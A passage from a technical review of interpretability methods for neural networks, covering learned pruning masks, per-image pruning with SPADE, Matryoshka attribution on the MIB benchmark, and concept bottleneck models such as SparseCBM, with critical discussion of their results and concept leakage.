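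$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln u - \ln(1-u) + \ln\alpha_i}{\beta}\right), \qquad m_i = \min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,s_i - 0.1)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At every step, $u$ is drawn at random between 0 and 1. $\beta$ is fixed at 0.66, and training adjusts $\alpha_i$. If $\ln\alpha_i = 0$, a draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $s_i \approx 0.03$, and the gate closes completely. A draw of 0.5 leaves it half open, and a draw of 0.9 opens it fully. Over many draws, this gate closes completely 17% of the time.

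If A and B both have gates like this, they sometimes close together and the answer fails. Training can prevent these failures by making one gate stay open, after which the penalty closes the other. The formula also gives the probability that a gate is at least partly open:

$$P(m_i > 0) = \sigma(\ln\alpha_i + 1.58)$$

The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of open gates, which gradient descent can reduce smoothly. After training, the researcher keeps each component whose probability is above one half and removes the rest.

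Voita and colleagues used gates of this kind in 2019, in the translation study where they also applied layer-wise relevance propagation. Their pruned model kept only a few attention heads and worked about as well as the original. But they continued to train the model's weights, so the remaining heads may have learned to do what the removed heads did. In 2021, Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over BERT's individual weights to find a subnetwork for a particular task.

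Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, puts the gates on connections and lets the researcher choose the sparsity in advance. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give its penalty as

$$\lambda_1(t-s) + \lambda_2(t-s)^2$$

where $t$ is the target sparsity and $s$ is the current one. Training increases $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for as long as the mask falls short of the target, so the pressure to remove connections grows until the mask reaches it. A researcher who wants subnetworks of several sizes has to train a new mask for each.

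#### Masks at several levels

Edge Pruning treats each feed-forward layer as one block. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning*, from December 2025, puts gates on attention and feed-forward blocks, on heads and on neurons, and trains them all together. If a block's gate closes, everything inside the block goes too. The full objective is

$$(1-\lambda)\Big[D + \max\big(0,\;\mu - (\ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{wrong}})\big)\Big] + \lambda\sum_i P(m_i>0)$$

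where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full model's output, $\ell_{\text{right}}$ and $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ are the logits of the right and wrong answers, $\mu$ is a chosen margin, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and size.

The middle term is a drawback for explanation because it rewards the subnetwork for giving the right answer even when the full model gives the wrong one. It can also push the subnetwork's logit difference above the full model's. Without that term, the objective would only reward matching the full model.

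The paper compares four methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2. Edge attribution patching ranks connections by a gradient estimate, and DiscoGP learns masks over connections and individual weights together.

| Method | Heads removed | Feed-forward layers removed | Neurons removed | Divergence from full model | Logit difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 19% | 0% | 0% | 2.45 | −0.18 | 0% |
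| Edge Pruning | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0.17 | 3.62 | 95.2% |
| DiscoGP | 59% | 0% | 0% | 6.69 | 8.75 | 93.1% |
| Multi-granular node pruning | 76% | 50% | 74% | 0.47 | 5.01 | 95.8% |

DiscoGP's subnetwork has high accuracy, but its divergence of 6.69 means its output is very different from the full model's. The subnetwork would therefore be a poor explanation of how the full model arrives at its answer. Node pruning removed far more heads and neurons than Edge Pruning, but its divergence was almost three times as high.

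The table also measures size in a way that favours node pruning. Edge Pruning removes connections, and a head or layer probably counts as kept if even one of its connections remains. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method would stay closer to the full model at the same size. Node pruning did need less memory, between a third and an eleventh of what the earlier methods used, and could run on Llama 3.1-8B with a single 40-gigabyte graphics processor.

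Because a learned mask is trained, the search might build a new solution instead of finding the one the model uses. Earlier researchers showed that even networks with random weights can contain subnetworks that do a task well. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning* argues that the search is more likely to build a new solution with zero or mean ablation. It uses altered prompts instead because they supply evidence for a wrong answer, which the kept components have to overcome. This makes an accidental solution harder to find but does not rule one out.

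### Pruning for a single input

ACDC and learned masks usually look for one subnetwork that works on many prompts. *SPADE* (Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues, 2023), developed for image classifiers, instead prunes the model separately for each image to be explained, then applies an ordinary explanation tool to what is left.

SPADE first makes many variants of the image by cropping it, changing its colours or masking part of it. It runs them all through the original model and records the inputs $X_i$ and outputs $Y_i$ of each layer $i$. It then looks for a sparse set of weights that gives nearly the same outputs:

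$$\tilde W_i = \arg\min_{W}\;\lVert W X_i - Y_i\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{with at most } \rho K_i \text{ non-zero weights}$$

where $K_i$ is the number of weights in the layer and $\rho$ is the share to keep. Each layer has to match only its own original outputs, so the layers can go through this step in parallel.

Suppose a unit computes $y = 2x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 3x_3$, and the image gives inputs of 1, 5 and 0. The output is 2.5. The largest weight, 3, can be removed without changing the output for this image because its input is 0. If SPADE may keep only one weight, it can keep the first and raise it from 2 to 2.5, which gives the same output.

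Raising the second weight to 0.5 would work just as well on this image, so we need the image's variants to choose between the two solutions. If $x_1$ rises to 2 in one variant and the other inputs stay the same, the true output is 4.5. The first solution gives 5 and the second gives 2.5, so the first is better. Wu and Barez used paraphrases in a similar way to explain single answers.

The example also shows a weakness of SPADE. Like Optimal Brain Surgeon, it can change the weights it keeps, so the result is not strictly a subnetwork of the original model. These changes are meant to preserve each layer's output on this image, but the pruned model may not compute that output in the same way.

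The most accurate version of SPADE takes about 16.5 minutes per image to prune ResNet50, a standard image classifier. A less accurate solver takes 23 seconds, or about 3 seconds per image when it processes 25 images together.

#### Results on images

To test SPADE, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues trained a classifier to give a particular wrong answer whenever an emoji appeared in the picture. For example, it labeled a fox with a heart emoji as a "goose". They made saliency maps, which rank pixels by how much they influenced the answer. Since the emoji caused the mistake, a good map should rank its pixels highest. A map scores 100% if every pixel in the emoji ranks above every pixel outside it, and 50% is the score expected by chance.

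Pruning first improved all ten ways of making the maps, reducing the average error (100% minus the score) from 8.99% to 3.45%. The faster version reduced it to 5.66%. An earlier method, which retrains only the classifier's last layer to be sparse and uses the same pruned model for every image, reduced it to 8.50%.

In a separate test on 100 images, pruning improved the average score only when the researchers pruned the model for the image they were explaining. The score was 90.1% without pruning and 95.6% with pruning for that image. It fell to 69.7% when they pruned for a different image with the same emoji, and to 59.3% when they pruned for a random image. The improvement clearly came from pruning for the right image and not from sparsity in general. Gentler pruning might have done less damage with other images, though, because the researchers had chosen how much to prune each layer with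 single-image pruning in mind.

The right answer is known for the planted emoji, but an emoji is small and compact, and the evidence in ordinary pictures may be more scattered. For ordinary pictures, the researchers added pixels to a blank image in order of importance and measured how quickly the original model became confident. The faster version of SPADE raised the average score from 44.2% to 47.2%. But LIME, the best of the ten methods, scored 73.2% without pruning and 65.4% with it, so LIME users would do better without SPADE on this measure.

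Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also ran a user study with 24 volunteers. They took 100 pictures that a classifier had misclassified and marked two regions in each, one linked to the right class and one to the class the model chose. Volunteers saw an artificial image designed to activate one class's neuron strongly, and chose which region they thought activated that neuron. They picked the expected region 69.8% of the time when the artificial image came from a pruned model, and 56.7% when it came from the original.

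More than half of this gain came from volunteers being more willing to answer. The share who could not decide fell from 22.9% to 12.6%, while the success rate among those who did decide rose from 73.6% to 79.9%. The expected region came from applying another saliency method to the original model, so the study measures agreement with that method rather than with a known cause.

#### A small test on text

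All of these results are for image classifiers. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues report one small experiment on text, using BERT to classify film reviews and news articles. They pruned only the classification head, the small final part that turns BERT's internal state into a label, so the experiment didn't test pruning attention heads or feed-forward neurons.

After pruning with SPADE, the researchers used integrated gradients to rank the words by importance and deleted them in that order. Deleting the top word changed the label of 18.4% of film reviews without pruning and 17.7% with it, which is slightly worse. For news articles, the share rose from 3.5% to 3.7%. The share of words they had to delete before the label changed fell from 36.0% to 34.3% for reviews and from 42.9% to 42.1% for news, which is slightly better. These differences are too small and mixed to show that SPADE would help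 explain an answer from a model like GPT-2 or Llama.

### Reading the curve and choosing where to stop

A useful way to choose a subnetwork's size is to plot how much of the output survives at each level of sparsity. Researchers usually scale the measure so that 1 means the full model's value and 0 means the value after replacing every component:

$$F(k) = \frac{m(k) - m(0)}{m(N) - m(0)}$$

Here $m(k)$ is the logit difference with $k$ of the $N$ components kept. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on a prompt with the names swapped, which supplies the replacement values. The following invented results show a typical curve.

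| Components kept | Logit difference | $F(k)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 2% | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 1% | −1.8 | 0.20 |

For an explanation, the score should be close to 1, not as high as possible. The subnetwork with 20% of the components has the highest score, but it isn't the best match because pruning has removed components that favoured "Mary", so it favours "John" more strongly than the full model does.

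In this example, a score of 0.5 would mean no preference between the names, so a score of 0.55 does not mean that half the decision has survived. The zero point of the scale depends on the replacement values, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing them.

If the researcher only requires "John" to stay ahead, the smallest acceptable subnetwork in the table keeps 2% of the components. If $F(k)$ must be within 0.1 of 1, the smallest keeps 5%. The 5% subnetwork better explains the strength of the preference. It is also less fragile, since a small change in the prompt could easily reverse the 2% subnetwork's logit difference of 0.3.

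It is best to set the tolerance before seeing the curve, to avoid picking whichever size gives the neatest explanation. When a curve stays near 1 and then drops sharply, as this one does below 5%, the natural place to stop pruning is just before the drop. If the curve slopes down gradually, no size stands out, and the researcher should report several. It also helps to compare the curve with one for components removed in random order, because if the model can still do the task after random pruning, the task doesn't need a carefully chosen subnetwork.

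### One ranking for every size

Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, learns a single ranking that gives a subnetwork of any size. (Aryaman Arora also led the study of neurons in subject-verb agreement.) Every component starts with a score of 0. At each training step, the method picks a random number of components to keep, $k$, and a random pair of prompts, one normal and one altered. It sets the gates to

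$$m_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$$

where $s_i$ is the component's score and $c_k$ is a constant chosen so that the gates add up to $k$. It then runs the model, measures the logit difference and adjusts the scores to raise it.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. If $k=1$, the constant is about −1.11 and the gates are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. If $k=2$, the constant is about 1.11 and the gates are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every gate opens further as $k$ increases, but their order stays the same. After training, the researcher keeps the top $k$ components fully open and closes the rest, so each subnetwork contains all the smaller ones.

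Forcing each subnetwork to contain the smaller ones could exclude the best subnetwork at some sizes. To test this, Arora and colleagues used two older methods to train separate masks at different sparsities. On average, 97% of a smaller subnetwork's components also appeared in a larger subnetwork with the first method, and 90% with the second. The restriction therefore seems mild, although the overlap with the second method was only about 80% for some exam questions.

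### Comparing the methods on a benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares search methods on the same tasks. It has 12 combinations of model and task, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. Its main score is the area under $F(k)$ as the share of components kept goes from 0.1% to 100%.

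Arora and colleagues report that Matryoshka attribution leads the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6 when it ranks connections, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. The leaderboard uses a secret test set. They also tuned and ran other methods themselves, with these average scores on the benchmark's validation prompts:

| Method | Heads and feed-forward layers | Connections |
|---|---|---|
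| Gradient times change in activation | 0.46 | – |
| Replacing each component alone | 1.15 | – |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 1.61 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1.32 | – |
| Learned mask at one sparsity (Edge Pruning or its version for whole components) | 1.35 | 2.53 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 6.59 |

Replacing components one at a time measures each component's effect exactly, yet it scored lower than several methods that only estimate it. This is probably because it tests each component only with everything else intact, while integrated gradients and Matryoshka attribution also use runs in which other components have changed. Learning from the combined effects clearly helped, since the average was only 1.33 when Arora and colleagues used the same random gates but never updated the scores between steps.

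Training many masks of different sizes and choosing the right one for each point on the curve also helped the older methods. On the test prompts, this cut the gap between learned masks for whole components and Matryoshka attribution from 0.44 to 0.21, but it took about 50 times as much compute.

#### What a high score means

The benchmark's main score is a poor guide to which method explains a model best. Subnetworks that matched the full model at every size would score almost exactly 1. A score of 5.6 means that the subnetworks' logit differences are, on average, far larger than the full model's. These subnetworks are very good at producing the right answer, but they don't reproduce the full model's balance between the answers.

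Arora and colleagues acknowledge that values above 1 at some sizes can hide values below 1 at others. They also point out that large subnetworks dominate the score. About nine-tenths of the area comes from subnetworks that keep more than 10% of the components, but most published explanations are much smaller.

In one of Arora and colleagues' experiments, the training goal made a large difference. On ten tasks, Matryoshka attribution scored 1.67 when it learned to maximise the logit difference, but 0.98 when it learned to match the full model's output, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second version is probably the better choice for explanation because its score is closer to 1, even though it would rank lower on the leaderboard. The table's comparison also puts Edge Pruning at some disadvantage as an explanation method, since Bhaskar and colleagues designed it to match the full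 model but Arora and colleagues trained it to maximise the logit difference.

Arora and colleagues propose a measure called compactness, which rewards small subnetworks. It records how often the right answer has a higher logit than its rival and gives equal weight to each tenfold change in size. Matryoshka attribution has a much smaller advantage on this measure. For some kinds of component, integrated gradients did slightly better unless Matryoshka attribution was trained more often on small subnetworks, and that change lowered its main score. The two training goals in the previous experiment also tied on compactness, at 0.52.

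#### Where the methods disagree

Matryoshka attribution and the weaker gradient methods mostly agreed about attention heads but disagreed about feed-forward layers. An explanation based on heads is therefore less likely to depend on the researcher's choice of method. One exception is a head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues found copies the name into the answer. Matryoshka attribution, relevance propagation and the learned masks all ranked it highly, while integrated gradients and single replacement ranked it near the bottom. Other heads may compensate when only this one is replaced.

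The replacement value can also change which method looks best. When Arora and colleagues repeated their tests with zero ablation, Matryoshka attribution still did well, but some gradient methods that had done well with altered prompts did much worse. Relevance propagation held up far better than expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples one random point on the path per prompt. Zero is often far from a component's normal values, which probably makes gradient estimates less accurate.

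In their audit, Eswar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did well under zeroing, but they removed rows of weight matrices and measured perplexity, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A method's rank on a benchmark that uses altered prompts is still weak evidence of how it will perform under zero ablation, so researchers who plan to zero components should first compare search methods that way.

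## Tying pruned subnetworks to named concepts

After pruning a model down to a subnetwork, researchers still have to work out what its parts do. They can instead choose the concepts in advance and train the model to reach its decision through them. They can then prune the model separately for each concept, so that each subnetwork is already labeled with the concept it was pruned for.

### Concept bottleneck models

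A concept bottleneck model decides in two steps. It predicts a short list of concepts that people have named, then computes its answer from those predictions. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for image classifiers in 2020. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes the steps as

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

where $x$ is the input, $\hat c$ is the list of predicted concepts and $\hat y$ is the predicted label. The function $f$ is usually a weighted sum, so anyone can see how much each concept added to the result.

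*Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Bo and colleagues, 2023) adapts the design to language models that classify reviews. For a restaurant review, the concepts are food, ambiance, service and noise, and each can be positive, negative or unknown. A small added layer turns the model's internal state into one number between 0 and 1 for each concept. Roughly, a high number means positive, a low one means negative, and one in the middle means the review doesn't say.

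### How SparseCBM finds a subnetwork for each concept

An ordinary concept bottleneck shows how the concepts produce the label, but not how the language model gets from the words to the concepts. *Sparsity-Guided Holistic Explanation for LLMs with Interpretable Inference-Time Intervention* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SparseCBM, a system intended to fill this gap. SparseCBM gives each concept its own mask over the language model's weights, so that one subnetwork predicts the food concept, another predicts the service concept, and so on.

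The first step is to fine-tune the whole model, which means training it further on labelled reviews. The training minimizes a joint loss:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{concept}}$$

Each term is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct value. Tan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5 by default, so concept errors count five times as much as label errors. If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.5 and the right concept value a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 5 × 0.105, or about 1.22.

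They then split the loss into one part per concept and prune the model for each part, using a second-order score based on Hassibi and Stork's. They estimate the curvatures from the gradients on a sample of examples. With $K$ concepts, the default sparsity is

$$s \ge 1 - \frac{1}{K}$$

With four concepts, each mask removes at least 75% of the weights, and with ten it would remove at least 90%. The subnetworks are then small enough that they could in principle share no weights.

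The finished model predicts

$$\hat y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_k\,\sigma\big(\psi_k \cdot f_{M_k\odot\theta}(x)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the language model's weights, $M_k$ is the mask for concept $k$, and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask, so removed weights become zero. The language model's internal state is $f$, which $\psi_k$ and the sigmoid $\sigma$ turn into the concept's number, and $\phi_k$ is the concept's weight in the final sum. Since each concept uses a different set of weights, the language model has to run once for each concept.

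### One review at three levels

Suppose a review reads "The lobster was superb and the waiter was friendly", and the model gives these invented values:

| Concept | Activation | Weight in the final sum | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| Service | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

At the concept level, food mattered more than service, contributing 1.08 of the total of 1.48. The two activations are similar, so most of the difference comes from the weights.

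At the subnetwork level, the explanation is the mask for each concept, which Tan and colleagues display as a heatmap. At the token level, they use gradients to measure how strongly each word affects a concept's subnetwork. In this review, "lobster" and "superb" should score highest for food, and "waiter" and "friendly" for service. A user could therefore trace the label back to food, then to a set of weights, and then to "lobster".

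A concept can have a nonzero contribution even when the review never mentions it. Suppose noise has a weight of 1 and an activation of 0.5 because the review doesn't mention it. Its contribution is then 0.5, more than that of service. Subtracting a typical value from each activation before multiplying by the weight avoids this. If the typical value is 0.5 for every concept, the contributions become 0.48 for food, 0.15 for service and 0 for noise.

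If the model chooses a rating from one to five stars, each concept also has a separate weight for each rating. To explain why the model chose four stars rather than five, we need the difference between each concept's weights for those two ratings, much as the logit difference compares two words.

### Correcting a concept during use

Concept bottlenecks let a user correct the model by overwriting a concept's value. Suppose the model calls a review positive when the total is above 1, and the user knows that the food was bad. Lowering the food activation from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces the total from 1.48 to 0.52, so the label changes to negative. Lowering service to 0.1 instead gives a total of 1.13, so the label stays positive.

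Tan, Bo and colleagues tested this on restaurant reviews. To mark a concept as negative, unknown or positive, they set its activation to the 5th, 50th or 95th percentile of its values in training. Accuracy on the final label rose substantially as they corrected more concepts, and fell when they set concepts at random. The model's answers therefore depend on the concept values.

Overwriting a value fixes only one answer. The language model's weights stay the same, so it will make the same mistake if it sees the review again. SparseCBM instead corrects the mask of the mispredicted concept:

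1. Compute the gradient of each mask entry on the review with the mistake.
2. Give every weight a saliency score, the absolute value of its gradient times the weight.
3. Remove the kept weights with the lowest saliency, up to 1% of all the weights in the language model.
4. Restore the same number of removed weights, choosing those with the highest saliency.

The weight values stay frozen, as do the layers that compute the concepts and the label. Sparsity also stays the same, because each correction restores as many weights as it removes. In OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, a correction would swap about 1.25 million weights for as many others. This is 1% of the model, or 4% of a subnetwork that keeps a quarter of the model's weights.

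Saliency ignores the sign of the gradient, so a weight that would make the mistake worse can score as highly as one that would fix it. Tan and colleagues also adjust the mask with the joint loss, which does account for the sign. But the joint loss includes both the correct label and the correct concept, so the procedure they describe needs both.

One example correction involves a film review that praises Liam Neeson and most of the cast of a remake but criticizes Owen Wilson. The correction changed the model's label for the acting from negative to positive and also improved its label for the whole review.

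The broader test used restaurant reviews and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Tan and colleagues report that accuracy improved for both concepts and labels, and that changing 1% of the weights worked best. They also say the findings hold for other models, but show measurements only for DistilBERT. Because the masks are trained on the correct answers to the test reviews, that training could explain part of the improvement. Correcting the masks on one set of reviews and measuring accuracy on another would be more convincing.

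In normal use, people may not know when the model gets a concept wrong. Tan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning-Free Accountable Intervention for LLM Deployment*, tried to solve this with CLEAR, a system that looks for predictions the model is unsure about. Its language model contains many small parallel networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each concept. If the model is unsure about both a concept's value and which experts to use, CLEAR activates more experts.

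With T5, a language model from Google, using extra experts only where CLEAR was uncertain raised its concept score on restaurant reviews from 89.63 to 91.25. (The score is macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms.) Using the true labels to find the mistakes raised it to 91.98, so uncertainty gave about two-thirds of the possible gain. Using extra experts on every review lowered the score to 86.62, so choosing the right cases mattered. But CLEAR can't catch mistakes that the model makes confidently. It also trains its separate parts from the start instead of pruning a finished model.

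### Results on restaurant and film reviews

Tan and colleagues tested SparseCBM on two datasets in which people had labelled both the concepts and the overall verdict. CEBaB has 5,113 restaurant reviews with five possible ratings, including 1,685 for testing. IMDB-C has 200 film reviews labelled positive or negative, with 100 for training and only 50 for testing. The IMDB-C concepts are acting, storyline, emotion and cinematography.

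The table gives accuracy in percent. "Standard" is the language model fine-tuned without concepts, "dense" is a concept bottleneck without pruning, and "sparse" is SparseCBM.

| Model | CEBaB concepts (dense / sparse) | CEBaB ratings (standard / dense / sparse) | IMDB-C concepts (dense / sparse) | IMDB-C verdicts (standard / dense / sparse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 81.1 / 82.0 | 70.3 / 63.9 / 64.7 | 67.5 / 68.4 | 77.1 / 76.5 / 76.9 |
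| BERT | 83.2 / 83.5 | 67.9 / 66.9 / 66.9 | 68.2 / 69.8 | 78.3 / 77.3 / 76.5 |
| RoBERTa | 82.6 / 82.8 | 71.8 / 70.1 / 70.3 | 69.9 / 70.2 | 82.2 / 81.4 / 81.5 |
| OPT-125M | 85.4 / 86.2 | 70.8 / 68.9 / 68.9 | 68.7 / 70.0 | 84.3 / 81.8 / 82.6 |
| OPT-350M | 87.8 / 87.3 | 71.6 / 69.9 / 68.2 | 72.6 / 73.3 | 86.4 / 84.5 / 85.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.0 / 89.9 | 74.7 / 73.6 / 73.8 | 76.8 / 76.4 | 88.4 / 85.7 / 86.6 |

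On CEBaB, SparseCBM's concept accuracy was never more than half a point below that of the dense version, although each concept used at most a quarter of the weights. Larger models could be pruned more heavily, but too much pruning made all of them worse.

The bottleneck itself made label predictions less accurate, with SparseCBM scoring below the standard model in all twelve comparisons. Tan and colleagues call this a slight dip, which is fair for most of the models, but DistilBERT lost 5.6 points on CEBaB.

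The concept accuracies are less impressive than they look because some values are much more common than others. For example, 79% of the CEBaB reviews don't mention noise. Always choosing the most common value for each concept would be right about 58% of the time on CEBaB and 44% on IMDB-C.

The IMDB-C results can't show which version is better because the test set has only 50 reviews. Each review accounts for 2 percentage points, and an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Averaging three runs, as Tan and colleagues did, doesn't reduce this error much if the test reviews stay the same.

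Even on CEBaB, the differences due to pruning are small compared with the difference between the two papers. Tan, Bo and colleagues reported a concept accuracy of 93.65% for a dense BERT bottleneck on CEBaB, while the SparseCBM paper reports 83.2% for what seems to be the same design. A change in training or scoring probably explains the gap.

### Whether each subnetwork belongs to its concept

The results show that a quarter of the weights is enough to predict each concept. To explain a prediction of "food", the mask must also select weights that are more relevant to food than the others, and the accuracies don't measure this.

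A simple control would be to predict food with a random mask of the same size in each layer, but neither the paper nor its appendices include this control. Another would be to predict food with the mask for service. If that worked nearly as well, the food mask would mostly contain weights useful for reading any review. SparseCBM has no result comparable to SPADE's, where pruning for the wrong image made explanations much worse.

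Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the masks also overlap, and that they didn't force the masks apart. Two random masks that each keep 25% of the weights would share about a quarter of their weights by chance, so the overlap suggests separate mechanisms only if it is well below that. If it is well above, the shared weights may have a more general function, such as recognizing praise.

The masks also may not fully describe the subnetworks. The prediction formula only switches weights on and off, but the pruning method in the appendix, like Hassibi and Stork's, also adjusts the remaining weights. If SparseCBM uses these adjustments, the food subnetwork contains weight values that were not in the fine-tuned model, and the mask's ones and zeros don't record them.

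Tan and colleagues say the masks identify the neurons responsible for each concept, but SparseCBM removes individual weights. A neuron may have some of its incoming weights in the food mask and others in the service mask, so the masks don't tie it to a single concept. A quarter of OPT-125M is about 31 million weights, far too many to inspect individually, and a heatmap mainly shows which regions of the model have more of these weights.

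SparseCBM is also only partly post-hoc. It prunes after training, but first it needs reviews with concept labels and a model fine-tuned to use those concepts. Its explanations apply only to that model. If a standard DistilBERT has already rated a review, SparseCBM can't explain that rating, and the fine-tuned model may give a different one.

### Concept leakage

A concept's name can be misleading even when the model predicts the concept correctly, because the predicted concept can also carry information about the label that doesn't belong to the concept. This is called concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of an image model that stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps it predict "male".

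*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. $C_i$ is the concept's true value, $\hat C_i$ is the model's version of it and $Y$ is the label.

Suppose 100 reviews all praise the food, but half give four stars and half give five. The true value of "food" is the same in every review, so it can't help predict the rating. But suppose the model's food activation is 0.85 for the four-star reviews and 0.95 for the five-star ones. Both count as positive, so concept accuracy is 100%, yet the activation carries one bit of information about the rating, enough to identify it exactly. The extra 0.1 might come from praise for the waiter. An explanation that attributes the higher rating to the food would then be wrong, and the error would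 not show up in the accuracy figures.

Several features of SparseCBM could allow leakage, though Tan and colleagues did not measure it. The model passes the exact activation to the final sum, not just "positive" or "negative", and it trains the concepts and the label together. Each concept's part of the loss also includes the error in predicting the label from that concept alone. The food subnetwork can therefore lower its loss by predicting the overall rating, and pruning may keep weights for that reason.

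One way to look for leakage is to correct a model's concepts and see whether its answers improve. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports that standard bottleneck models were very accurate on one image dataset but that correcting their concepts didn't help, which it attributes to leakage. Correcting the concepts did improve the answers of the dense language models of Tan, Bo and colleagues. But this doesn't rule out leakage, because a model can use its concepts and still leak some information through them.

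Researchers have also tried to measure leakage directly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares how well the predicted and true concepts predict the label, starting with the concepts least related to it. If predicted concepts that should be irrelevant still predict the label, they must contain extra information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure based on mutual information and tests it mainly on artificial data. The measure also behaved as expected in a preliminary test on jointly trained models that pass on exact activations, as SparseCBM does.

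A low leakage score doesn't guarantee a good explanation, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs of image model, with one training run each, and measured how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the label than the true concepts did. The score was 0.052 for the standard bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two others, and 0.002 for the fourth. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its concepts don't explain its answer.

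The simplest remedy is to pass on only the predicted category, so that 0.85 and 0.95 both become "positive". In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) instead penalize any information in a concept's representation beyond the concept itself during training. They argue that ordinary training requires a representation to predict its concept but doesn't keep other information out.

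Stopping leakage can reduce accuracy if the named concepts leave out something the task needs. For example, a review might give two stars because the restaurant lost a booking, which is hard to express in terms of food, ambiance, service or noise. Some designs therefore let extra information reach the answer by a side path around the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that removing such a path can make the model much worse at its task, but that keeping it gives the model a direct way to avoid using the concepts.

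### Newer concept bottlenecks for language models

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) removed the need for people to label the concepts in each text. ChatGPT lists concepts for each category, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. A smaller model then scores how similar each text is to each concept, and these scores replace human labels in training. The method worked with up to 476 concepts and 560,000 training texts, compared with four concepts and 1,755 training reviews in CEBaB.

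Sun and colleagues also correct the concept scores by setting a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belongs to a different label from the text's. On Yelp reviews, this raised accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the standard model's 97.8%. However, the correction uses the text's correct label. If a negative review praises the food, the training score for a positive concept such as "amazing flavors" becomes zero. The model then learns concept scores that partly signal the label, because the training data leaks it.

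They also switched off the "overpriced" concept, which changed the classification of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. Another language model classified 79% of those reviews as containing complaints about prices. The concept's name therefore fits most of the changes, but the remaining fifth or so are harder to explain.

Sun and colleagues' second system generates text with Llama3-8B. A few concepts can't determine every next word, so they added a side path of unlabelled neurons. To stop the model from relying on it for everything, they trained the side path so that a simple classifier couldn't identify the concepts from it. They tested the system by turning up one concept, such as "sport", and checking whether the generated text matched.

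| Dataset | Concept accuracy (without / with the extra training) | Text matches the chosen concept (without / with) |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 96.8% / 96.4% | 57% / 82% |
| Yelp | 98.3% / 98.6% | 69% / 95% |
| AG News | 94.2% / 94.4% | 52% / 85% |
| DBpedia | 99.3% / 99.2% | 21% / 76% |

Without the extra training, the model recognized the concepts almost perfectly but made little use of them when generating text. This is strong evidence that you can't tell from concept accuracy whether a concept affects the output. Even with the training, most of what determines the next word must still go through the unlabelled neurons, because the concepts are only broad categories such as sport or business news. The system can therefore help explain why a text is about sport, but not why it contains a particular word. It also doesn't identify which of Llama's weights produce each concept,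 which SparseCBM tries to do.

*Concept Layers* (2025) criticizes this approach for being specific to one task and placing concepts only in the last layer. *CLMN* (2025) points out that bottleneck models are still often less accurate than the original models, because the concepts don't capture all the information in the input.

Labels written by language models introduce errors. When Tan, Bo and colleagues added concepts and labels from ChatGPT to CEBaB, BERT's concept accuracy fell from 93.7% to 89.6%. Blending the human-labelled and machine-labelled examples during training raised it to 94.4%. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate how uncertain each machine-written label is and account for it in training.

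*AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method, tested on images and text, that comes closer to explaining an existing model. It selects a small set of features from a sparse autoencoder's large pool so that a simple predictor using them can match the original model's answers, whereas SparseCBM's training rewards correct answers. An automated agent names the selected features by changing the input or the features and observing the effects, so no person has to label concepts. But the predictor is still a separate model and could reach the same answers in a different way.

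## Testing what-if questions by switching parts off

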